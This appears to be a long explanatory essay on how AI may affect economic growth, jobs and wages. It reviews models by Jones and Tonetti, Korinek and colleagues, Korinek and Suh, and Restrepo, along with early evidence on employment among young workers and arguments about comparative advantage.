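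Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how strong this restraint might be. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so an abundance of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They then suppose that AI can do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of GDP. If s is the share of the economy that AI makes unlimited and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by:

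[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity between tasks | Output after cognitive work becomes unlimited |
|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times today's |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times today's |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times today's |
| 1 | Unlimited |

Even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth at Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity. If AI did 95 percent of all tasks without limit, output would be about 3.6 times today's. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at the other 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

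Automating the last 5 percent changes the outcome completely, because output would no longer depend on human work. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough across tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that growth can explode once machines have taken over all the essential tasks, so the two groups agree more than their headlines suggest. The deciding assumption is how soon, if ever, machines take over those tasks.

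Jones and Tonetti simulated two speeds of automation. In the slower case, automation continues at the pace seen across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13 percent above its previous trend. For about 75 years, the path looks the same whether machines will eventually do everything or some tasks will always need people, so economists could not use growth figures from the middle of the century to tell which outcome to expect.

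In the faster case, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. With a feedback, Φ, of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, the simple equation gives about 22 years until income becomes infinite. The full simulation gives about 40 years because the tasks people still do slow growth.

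These numbers come from a draft marked "preliminary" and have been changing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a later version, puts growth in the fastest case at 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

The slower case is also close to the threshold. Jones and Tonetti calculate its Φ as 0.95, using a long-run capital share of 36 percent. But their formula and listed inputs give a share of 41 percent, which would raise Φ to about 1.13 and eventually make growth explosive. This would hardly matter for policy today, since the explosion would be more than 300 years away under the simple equation.

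A larger weakness in Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence is their measure of past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". From these estimates they calculate that machines across American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

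Past automation may also be a poor guide to AI that can learn new tasks without a separate machine for each one. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. That is possible if AI becomes superhuman at many tasks while construction, care work and laboratory experiments still depend on people.

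The six-year singularity depends on equally uncertain assumptions about how far better software can speed up the rest of the economy. Someone judging a growth scenario should therefore ask which essential tasks still need people each year, and how easily the economy can do without them. Sytsma's Agent World has no such tasks, so only the supply of compute and agents limits its growth.

Bottlenecks may not delay AI's dangers as much as they delay growth. Jones notes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, whereas serious damage may require breaking only one. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system long before AI automates the rest of the economy.

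## Estimating jobs and pay up to 2030

AI could put many people out of work long before it removes the last bottleneck to growth. Korinek and colleagues built their Anthropic Institute model to estimate how AI might change American jobs and pay between 2026 and 2030, while people still do most of the work. Readers can try their own assumptions in an online version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

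### From tasks to output

The model divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and divides each task into instances, such as one contract review. Total output depends on all the instances together:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the output of instance i, and Σ means adding up over all instances. The weight ωᵢ is instance i's share of spending in 2024, before the use of large language models had spread. The elasticity of substitution between instances is σ, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. At that value the formula becomes much simpler:

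Y = 1 ÷ Σ(ωᵢ² ÷ yᵢ)

If the output of instances that make up 12 percent of spending doubles and nothing else changes, total output rises by 6.4 percent. With perfect substitutes, it would rise by 12 percent.

A second equation describes how people and machines produce each instance:

yᵢ = (A × αL × ℓᵢ) + (αK × kᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ and kᵢ are the labour and capital that go into the instance, while αL and αK measure how productive labour and capital are at it. A is the stock of ideas, which makes all labour more productive. Because the equation adds the two terms, firms give each instance to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

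### Automation and augmentation

AI can make contract reviews cheaper in two ways. With augmentation, a lawyer uses AI to get through more contracts. With automation, AI reviews the contract without the lawyer and counts as capital in the model. Korinek and colleagues assume the cost falls by the same amount either way.

The overall gain in productivity is therefore also about the same. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, firms use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and the gain per instance is 0.45. That gain is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57 percent rise in productivity. Labour's 60 percent share of income converts the result into a gain for the whole economy:

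0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent

Who gains depends heavily on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. A lawyer who uses AI to help with a review still earns the fee, but if AI replaces the lawyer, the whole fee goes to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the worst version "so-so" automation, where workers lose tasks and the economy gains little.

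New tasks for people can offset some of the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1987 and 2017 the American economy created about half as many new tasks as it automated. Korinek and colleagues use that ratio in their mildest scenario and assume no new tasks in their most extreme one.

The estimate of the current mix of automation and augmentation comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Automation appears to make up about half of the use in Claude's chat service and about three quarters of the use through the interface that businesses build into their own software. This is a rough guide at best, since someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter may never have paid anyone to write one.

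### Slow capital and the search for new jobs

If investors could supply unlimited data centres and other capital without needing a higher return, workers would eventually receive the entire productivity gain, because firms would compete for them. Average pay in the middle scenario would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. But capital takes time to finance and build, so its owners can charge more while it is scarce. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. Under that assumption, the rental price rises by 4.6 percent and the gain in pay shrinks to 1.9 percent.

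The model also separates workers in cognitive occupations from all others. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4 percent of American workers. In the model, AI affects tasks only in these occupations. As the economy grows, employers need more people in all other occupations, such as construction and care work, so some office workers have to switch to those jobs.

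In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move between the two groups. To match that rate, the model treats a job search outside a worker's own group as 17 percent as effective as a search within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this figure to 8 and then 4 percent in the two more disruptive scenarios, partly because many people would be competing for jobs that employers had not yet created.

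Pay in cognitive jobs also adjusts slowly. Each year it moves halfway to the level at which firms would employ everyone displaced. Until pay reaches that level, firms leave vacancies unfilled and, if that doesn't reduce their workforce enough, lay people off.

### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026. The table's task percentages weight each task by how much employers paid for it before AI.

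| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that is automation | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 0–50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

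In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all the work in today's economy, which is equal to 48 percent of cognitive work. The study's abstract gives the share of cognitive work ("almost half"), while Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the share of all work ("nearly a third").

The next table gives the results at the start of 2030. "Path" means what would have happened without AI.

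| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GDP, compared with path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average pay, compared with path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
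| Total labour income, compared with path | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with path | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the substantial scenario would be unusual. Its growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the 4.7 percent the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. The labour share would fall by about four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

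In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Those who keep their jobs earn roughly 6 percent less after inflation than in mid-2026, and 11.5 percent less than they would have if their pay had kept rising by about 1.7 percent a year.

A quick calculation shows what happens to workers as a group. The labour share without AI is 60 percent in the paper's results, both at the start and in 2030, so total labour income in the extreme scenario, relative to its path, is:

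0.45 × 1.32 ÷ 0.60 = 0.99

Output is a third larger, but workers together earn about 99 percent of what they would have earned without AI. In the table, labour income is 0.5 percent above its path, and most of the difference comes from rounding the inputs. Either way, owners of capital receive essentially all the extra income.

It may seem odd that average pay rises by 9.7 percent when total labour income barely changes. The average covers only people with jobs, and unemployment has risen from 3.8 to 11.9 percent. Multiplying the higher pay by the smaller number of workers gives:

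1.097 × (0.881 ÷ 0.962) ≈ 1.005

So a scenario that reports only average pay can make workers look better off than they are.

Cognitive workers together lose 31 percent of their income, and workers in other jobs gain almost exactly that amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the cognitive workers' loss and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. They add that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent, and that communities hurt by Chinese imports mostly received no compensation.

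### How much the results depend on capital and pay

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how fast capital grows and how fast pay for cognitive work adjusts. They did not report cognitive workers' pay or unemployment for the runs that changed the capital growth assumption.

| Extreme scenario | GDP | Average pay | Cognitive pay | Cognitive unemployment |
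|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main version | +32.4% | +9.7% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Capital expands less readily | +21.3% | −9.2% | – | – |
| Unlimited capital at an unchanged return | +43.3% | +30.1% | – | – |
| Cognitive pay adjusts at once | +36.6% | +1.6% | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Cognitive pay adjusts very slowly | +29.2% | +11.9% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

With the same AI, average pay can fall by 9 percent or rise by 30 percent, depending on how readily capital expands. The main version assumes that it expands fairly readily, because investors around the world finance compute and builders can add it within a year or two. If shortages of power or chips delayed construction, workers would do worse.

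The last two rows show how cognitive workers could be struggling even if unemployment were low. If their pay adjusted immediately, almost all of them would have jobs, but they would earn little more than half of what they could have expected without AI.

Smaller economic gains can also be harder to share than larger ones. Korinek and colleagues combined the AI of the substantial scenario with the automation and job-search problems of the extreme scenario, and assumed that capital expands less readily. In this combined scenario, GDP was 7.2 percent above its path, but protecting cognitive workers' income would have taken 84 percent of the gain.

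### What the public expects

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

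The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. About half of that use would be automation, and a displaced worker would need around eight months to find a new job. Opinions varied widely, with about 30 percent of respondents thinking AI saved no time even on suitable tasks and 49 percent thinking it at least halved the time.

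Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above its path and cognitive unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

The model calculated these results from survey answers, since nobody in the survey forecast GDP or unemployment. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions about 2030 and were included. The number is this low partly because the survey asked other respondents about 2027.

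The wording of the capability question also affects the estimate. The median answer on the eight tasks implies that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. But people in cognitive jobs, asked about their own working hours, gave a median answer of 27 percent. At that level, AI would be able to do about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than even the modest scenario assumes. People seem to expect AI to transform work in general more than their own jobs.

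### What the model omits

The 34 percent gain for workers outside cognitive jobs depends on their work not being automated. Korinek and colleagues omit rapid progress in robotics, which could automate some of the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. Their results are therefore a poor guide to pay once AI can do all work.

The estimates also leave out falling demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, so other businesses may lose customers and lay off staff. This could make unemployment higher than the model predicts, especially in the extreme scenario.

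Another simplification makes the outcome look better for people who switch occupations. In the model, a former accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. Earlier research cited by Korinek and colleagues found that displaced workers usually earned 10 to 20 percent less in their next job, mostly when they changed occupation.

Politics could change the results in either direction. Brown mentions opposition to data centres and demands for a pause in AI development, both of which could slow adoption. Governments could also tax the gains and share them out. The model does not include a financial crisis or an AI catastrophe, so its extreme scenario is not a worst case.

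### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest warning sign in the United States is weak employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

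This does not mean that 19 percent of those jobs disappeared. As the researchers explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10 percent in the others. The gap compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19 percent lower

Several details fit the model's distinction between automation and augmentation. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising, particularly among experienced staff, where they use it more to complement workers. Base pay has changed little, as would be expected if pay adjusts slowly.

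The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in the 2025 version of the study flawed. In the new version, the gap remains after the researchers exclude technology firms and allow for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the differences also began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as suggestive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

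France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect because few firms have adopted it and little time has passed.

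A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

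The Bank of Canada found a growing risk of unemployment in occupations highly exposed to AI. The risk grew because unemployed people had more trouble getting hired, while workers in exposed and less exposed jobs left or lost them at similar rates. The comparison starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why the evidence fits more than one scenario

None of these findings identifies which scenario the United States is in. The modest scenario expects small effects throughout. The extreme one expects them to be small now and to grow quickly later, because AI's reach and its use both rise along S-shaped curves. Using the paper's formulas to fill in the years before 2030 gives the following shares of the economy's work done with AI:

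| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 4.5% | 12% | 30% |

Because AI does so little of the work in 2026, even large gains on individual tasks would barely change national figures. A collapse in hiring of young people could also be hard to see. If they held 8 percent of the jobs in exposed occupations, an 11 percent fall in their employment would lower total employment in those occupations by less than 1 percent.

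The lack of mass layoffs is weak evidence against the more disruptive scenarios. In the model, about 0.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month in normal times. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent over three and a half years, or about 0.1 percent a month, so employers as a whole could make the entire cut by not replacing people who leave. In the extreme scenario, it falls by an average of close to 0.6 percent a month, with most of the decline after 2027. Layoffs would then become unavoidable, but hiring would fall first, and young people looking for their first job would be among the first affected.

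The young workers' gap cannot resolve the question either, because the model does not separate workers by age. It treats everyone in cognitive jobs as interchangeable, so it cannot predict whether a new graduate will fare worse than an experienced manager. The gap could stay limited to beginners or spread to experienced workers as AI improves.

The current labour share is also a poor test, because official measures differ in which income they count as pay for work. Brown reports that the share fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, already below the substantial scenario's 56 percent for 2030. But the model starts from a conventional figure of 60 percent, so its predicted fall can only be compared with a change within the same measure.

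Korinek told Brown that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs. One of the better measures would be the use of AI within suitable tasks. It should rise from 10 percent in mid-2026 to about 12 percent by mid-2027 in the modest scenario and 19 percent in the extreme one. Counting the firms that use AI would not be enough, because a firm that tries it on one task counts the same as one that uses it for almost everything.

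## Estimating pay once AI can do all work

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, office workers who lose their jobs can still move into construction or care work. If machines could do those jobs too, no occupation would be left that only people could do. In the main models of such an economy, output soars and labour's share of it shrinks, but pay seems to rise in some models and fall in others.

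### Why automation can raise pay and then lower it

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they measure by the compute a machine needs to do them. Arithmetic takes almost none, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. People can do all the tasks, and the tasks complement one another.

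Automation raises productivity because firms can use plentiful machines for work that scarce people used to do. It also pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which makes them less scarce there. With a fixed amount of capital, wages rise at first because the productivity gain outweighs this crowding, then fall as the crowding becomes the larger effect.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to an economy with one unit of labour and four units of capital. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and a unit of labour does as much work as a unit of capital.

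| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Pay | Labour share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

When machines can do half the tasks, those tasks get four times as much capital as the human tasks get labour, so people are scarce and well paid. When machines can do 80 percent of the tasks, the whole workforce is crowded into the remaining fifth, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine. Pay has then already fallen to the level it would reach if machines could do all the work, even though a fifth of the tasks still need people.

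More capital can reverse this fall. If the economy doubles its capital to eight units while a fifth of the tasks still need people, pay rises from 1.0 to 2.8. If machines can do everything, the same doubling leaves pay at 1.0. Korinek and Suh therefore describe pay as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that labour income can persist close to full automation if machines make the remaining workers productive enough or capital grows enough.

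### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

The first three scenarios follow the paths Korinek proposed in 2023. In "business as usual", the complexity of human work has no limit, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output and pay both grow by about 2 percent a year.

The baseline AGI scenario reaches full automation after 20 years. Pay rises slightly, then collapses before machines can do everything, and output growth settles at 18 percent a year. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, and pay collapses after about three.

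The last scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Pay collapses, then starts to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough capital to make workers scarce again. For several years, a government that tracked only pay could not tell this scenario from one in which pay never recovers.

The 18 percent comes from a short calculation:

Long-run growth = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18

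The model assumes that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, that a tenth of it wears out each year, and that households discount the future by 4 percent a year. Another parameter, set to 2, reflects how strongly households prefer steady consumption to saving now and consuming more later. Together these values give growth of 18 percent a year, but if capital produced 0.4 units instead of 0.5, growth would be 13 percent. The 18 percent figure therefore depends on ordinary assumptions about capital and saving, and is not an estimate of what AGI can do.

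With the same numbers, pay growth depends heavily on the speed of automation when some tasks always remain for people. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, pay grows by 2 percent a year in the long run. At an automation rate of 9 percent, pay growth reaches its maximum of 18 percent. At a rate of 15 percent, pay growth drops to 6 percent, and at rates above 18 percent, pay collapses because capital cannot grow fast enough to match automation.

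The size of the collapse in pay is less certain than the collapse itself. Korinek and Suh assume that labour and capital are equally productive in every task machines can do, and they hold technology constant in these scenarios. If better equipment kept making people more productive after full automation, pay could settle at a higher level. Workers may also fare very differently from one another. In a version where people differ in skill, pay keeps rising for a shrinking minority who can still do work that machines cannot, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

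### Pay as the value of saved compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do any work given enough compute, and compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck because the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands too. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the compute has more valuable uses.

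Once AI does all the bottleneck work, a simple rule limits pay:

Highest possible pay = compute the worker saves × value of that compute

Nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to have AI do the same job. People who compete directly with AI earn this maximum. People in supplementary jobs that firms have not automated earn less, because firms would automate those jobs if pay rose that high.

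The rule also explains why the labour share falls towards zero. Suppose replacing the entire workforce would take 100 units of compute. If the economy has another 100 units, workers receive at most half of all income. If it has another 9,900, they receive at most 1 percent, even if their pay has not changed.

This limit could be far off. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second and equates each person's work to between 10^15 and 10^18. Compute would have to grow 8,000-fold to 8-million-fold just to match the world's eight billion people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as the capacity of all human brains combined, but that is Restrepo's upper figure for a single brain.

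### Whether pay ends up higher or lower than before

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it. He imagines a small group of workers who leave the AGI economy and produce things the old way. If they could produce more by leaving, the economy would not have been using their labour efficiently. In a competitive economy, they must therefore already earn at least what they could produce on their own.

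This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's collapse in pay because the two results use different baselines. Restrepo compares pay under full automation with pay in a pre-AGI economy that has no compute at all. In the table above, the two are equal, so workers are no worse off by that comparison. But pay under full automation is also about 60 percent below its level when machines could do half the tasks. Today's economy is somewhere in between, so Restrepo's result doesn't show whether present-day workers' pay will fall.

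In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They object that workers who wanted to go back to the old way of producing things would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee for wages fails in that case, though the combined income from work and scarce resources would still rise.

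The path to AGI affects who loses and when. If AI can do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total pay rises as they do. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, each breakthrough can automate a whole type of work at once. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly. Lichtenberg likens this premium to that of data-centre construction workers, who earn about 32 percent more than workers on other building projects, although a construction boom would raise their pay even if AI never automated anything.

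### Growth that follows compute

In Restrepo's basic model, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does research, growth is faster:

Growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10 percent a year, technology improves by 5 percent a year and output grows by 15 percent. The growth rate then stays constant, so there is no singularity.

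Korinek and Suh's model produces a singularity when AI automates research, because higher output pays for more capital, which speeds up research. Restrepo's model lacks this loop because it assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes, and this assumption is the main reason it produces no singularity. Thompson and colleagues recommend that future models include the production of compute.

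Both versions with automated research are better for workers than the versions without it. Restrepo's equations imply that pay would rise with technology, by 5 percent a year in the example. But output would grow three times as fast, so the labour share would keep falling.

### Testing the comparative advantage argument

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because everyone has a comparative advantage in something. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that this outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

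In Smith's example, an AI could use the same compute for either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up the $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient.

That conclusion depends on engineering staying so valuable. As compute grows, the most urgent engineering gets done, and the next project may be worth only $900. The AI is then more useful as a doctor. Restrepo makes a similar point about bottlenecks. An economy that used AI for some essential work and left the rest to a fixed number of people would become more and more lopsided, so firms eventually use AI for all the essential work. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require both trading partners to specialise. A very large partner can produce everything and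 set the prices at which the small one trades.

Another example shows that whether people can trade with AI is a separate question from how much they earn. Suppose that in one hour an AI can handle four appointments or write ten reports, while a person can handle one appointment or write one report. A person who spends an hour on appointments saves 15 minutes of AI time, while an hour spent on reports saves only 6 minutes. The person's comparative advantage is therefore in appointments. The table gives the value of AI time in meals to show what pay can buy.

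| Value of an AI hour | Most a person can earn per hour from appointments | Most a person can earn per hour from reports |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 meals | 25 meals | 10 meals |
| 20 meals | 5 meals | 2 meals |
| 1 meal | 0.25 meals | 0.1 meals |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row, and hiring them still saves AI time. But in the last row, a ten-hour day pays for two and a half meals and leaves nothing for rent. These figures are upper limits, and bargaining could leave people with less where employers do not have to compete for workers. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) makes the general point that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy enough food.

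Pay can also fall because AI gets faster. If an AI could handle 60 appointments an hour, a person who handled one would save only a minute of its time, worth 1.7 meals if an hour of AI time is worth 100. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a pay limit of 25 meals would fall below two within a year if food prices stayed the same. Cheaper AI would probably make food cheaper too, so the effect depends on how fast AI's price falls compared with the prices of the things people need to live.

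Smith replies that comparative advantage would still matter however much AI there is, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI and its opportunity cost would keep rising. But total value can rise without an additional hour of AI becoming more valuable. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level unless technology improves, and in Korinek and Suh's model it falls if a natural resource is scarce. The high-paying jobs Smith describes therefore depend on demand for AI keeping pace with its supply, which comparative advantage does not ensure.

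### Limits on compute

Smith's case for high pay relies on compute staying scarce. If there is never enough compute to do everything, AI time remains valuable, and so does the human work that saves it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar argument about essential physical work, which is easy for people but takes machines a great deal of compute. If replacing everyone who does an essential physical job would take more compute than the economy can ever have, people must keep doing some of that work.

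Thompson and colleagues find some support for such limits in the history of computer chips. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones. Scarce compute may therefore protect workers who compete with the best AI, but less so where a cheaper model is good enough.

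Governments could also create scarcity. Smith suggests limiting data centres so that AI does not take too much of the energy and land people need. Korinek and Suh model a government that slows automation to maximise pay growth. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government would start slowing automation after 14 years, and pay would then grow instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

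### Demand for work done by people

Customers may want a person to do some jobs even if a machine could do them equally well. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, names the "relational sector", where the human connection is part of the service, as one thing that may stay scarce.

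Restrepo doubts that many services need a human touch. An AI therapist that knew a patient perfectly, never tired and was always available might make up for not being human, though running it could take so much compute that people would keep the job anyway. Korinek and Suh, who are more open to the idea that some jobs need a human, find that pay could keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people.

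How much this would help depends on the share of income people spend on human work. Workers receive about 60 percent of income today. If that fell to 5 percent, their total pay would match today's once the economy was 12 times as large, which would take 15 years at 18 percent growth. At 0.5 percent, the economy would have to be 120 times as large. There is little reason to expect the share to stop at any particular level. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

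### Newly created tasks

Smith also points out that automation has not steadily narrowed the range of work people do. Nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, for example. After inflation, the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. The new job of writing prompts for an AI, for example, combines deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI that had all the basic abilities could do a new job as soon as somebody thought of it. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that the steady creation of jobs is a pattern from a time when people were the bottleneck, and that no economic law requires it to continue. Past rates of task creation are therefore useful for a scenario set in 2030 but of little use for an economy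 where AI can do everything.

### Competition for energy and land

Smith makes an exception for resources that both people and AI need. Cars replaced horses because stables took up valuable city land and horses needed human care. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Smith expects governments to prevent this, and thinks the difficulty of making chips might limit AI before energy does.

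Korinek and Suh show that a scarce resource can hold down pay even in their most favourable scenario, "business as usual". When they add a fixed natural resource that receives 10 percent of income, pay peaks after about 10 years. After 25 years, workers earn no more than machines, although some tasks still need people.

Under their equation, if the combined number of machines and workers rises a thousandfold after full automation while the supply of the resource stays fixed, output rises about 500-fold and pay halves. Doubling the productivity of the whole economy would offset that loss. Natural resources therefore threaten pay mainly if they take much more than 10 percent of income, or if technology stops improving.

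Barnett expects technology to stop improving eventually, because even 1 percent productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, a growing population of AI workers would push pay down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Starvation limited that earlier fall by making labour scarce again. With AI workers, pay could keep falling until it only covered the cost of running them, which may be less than a person needs to survive.

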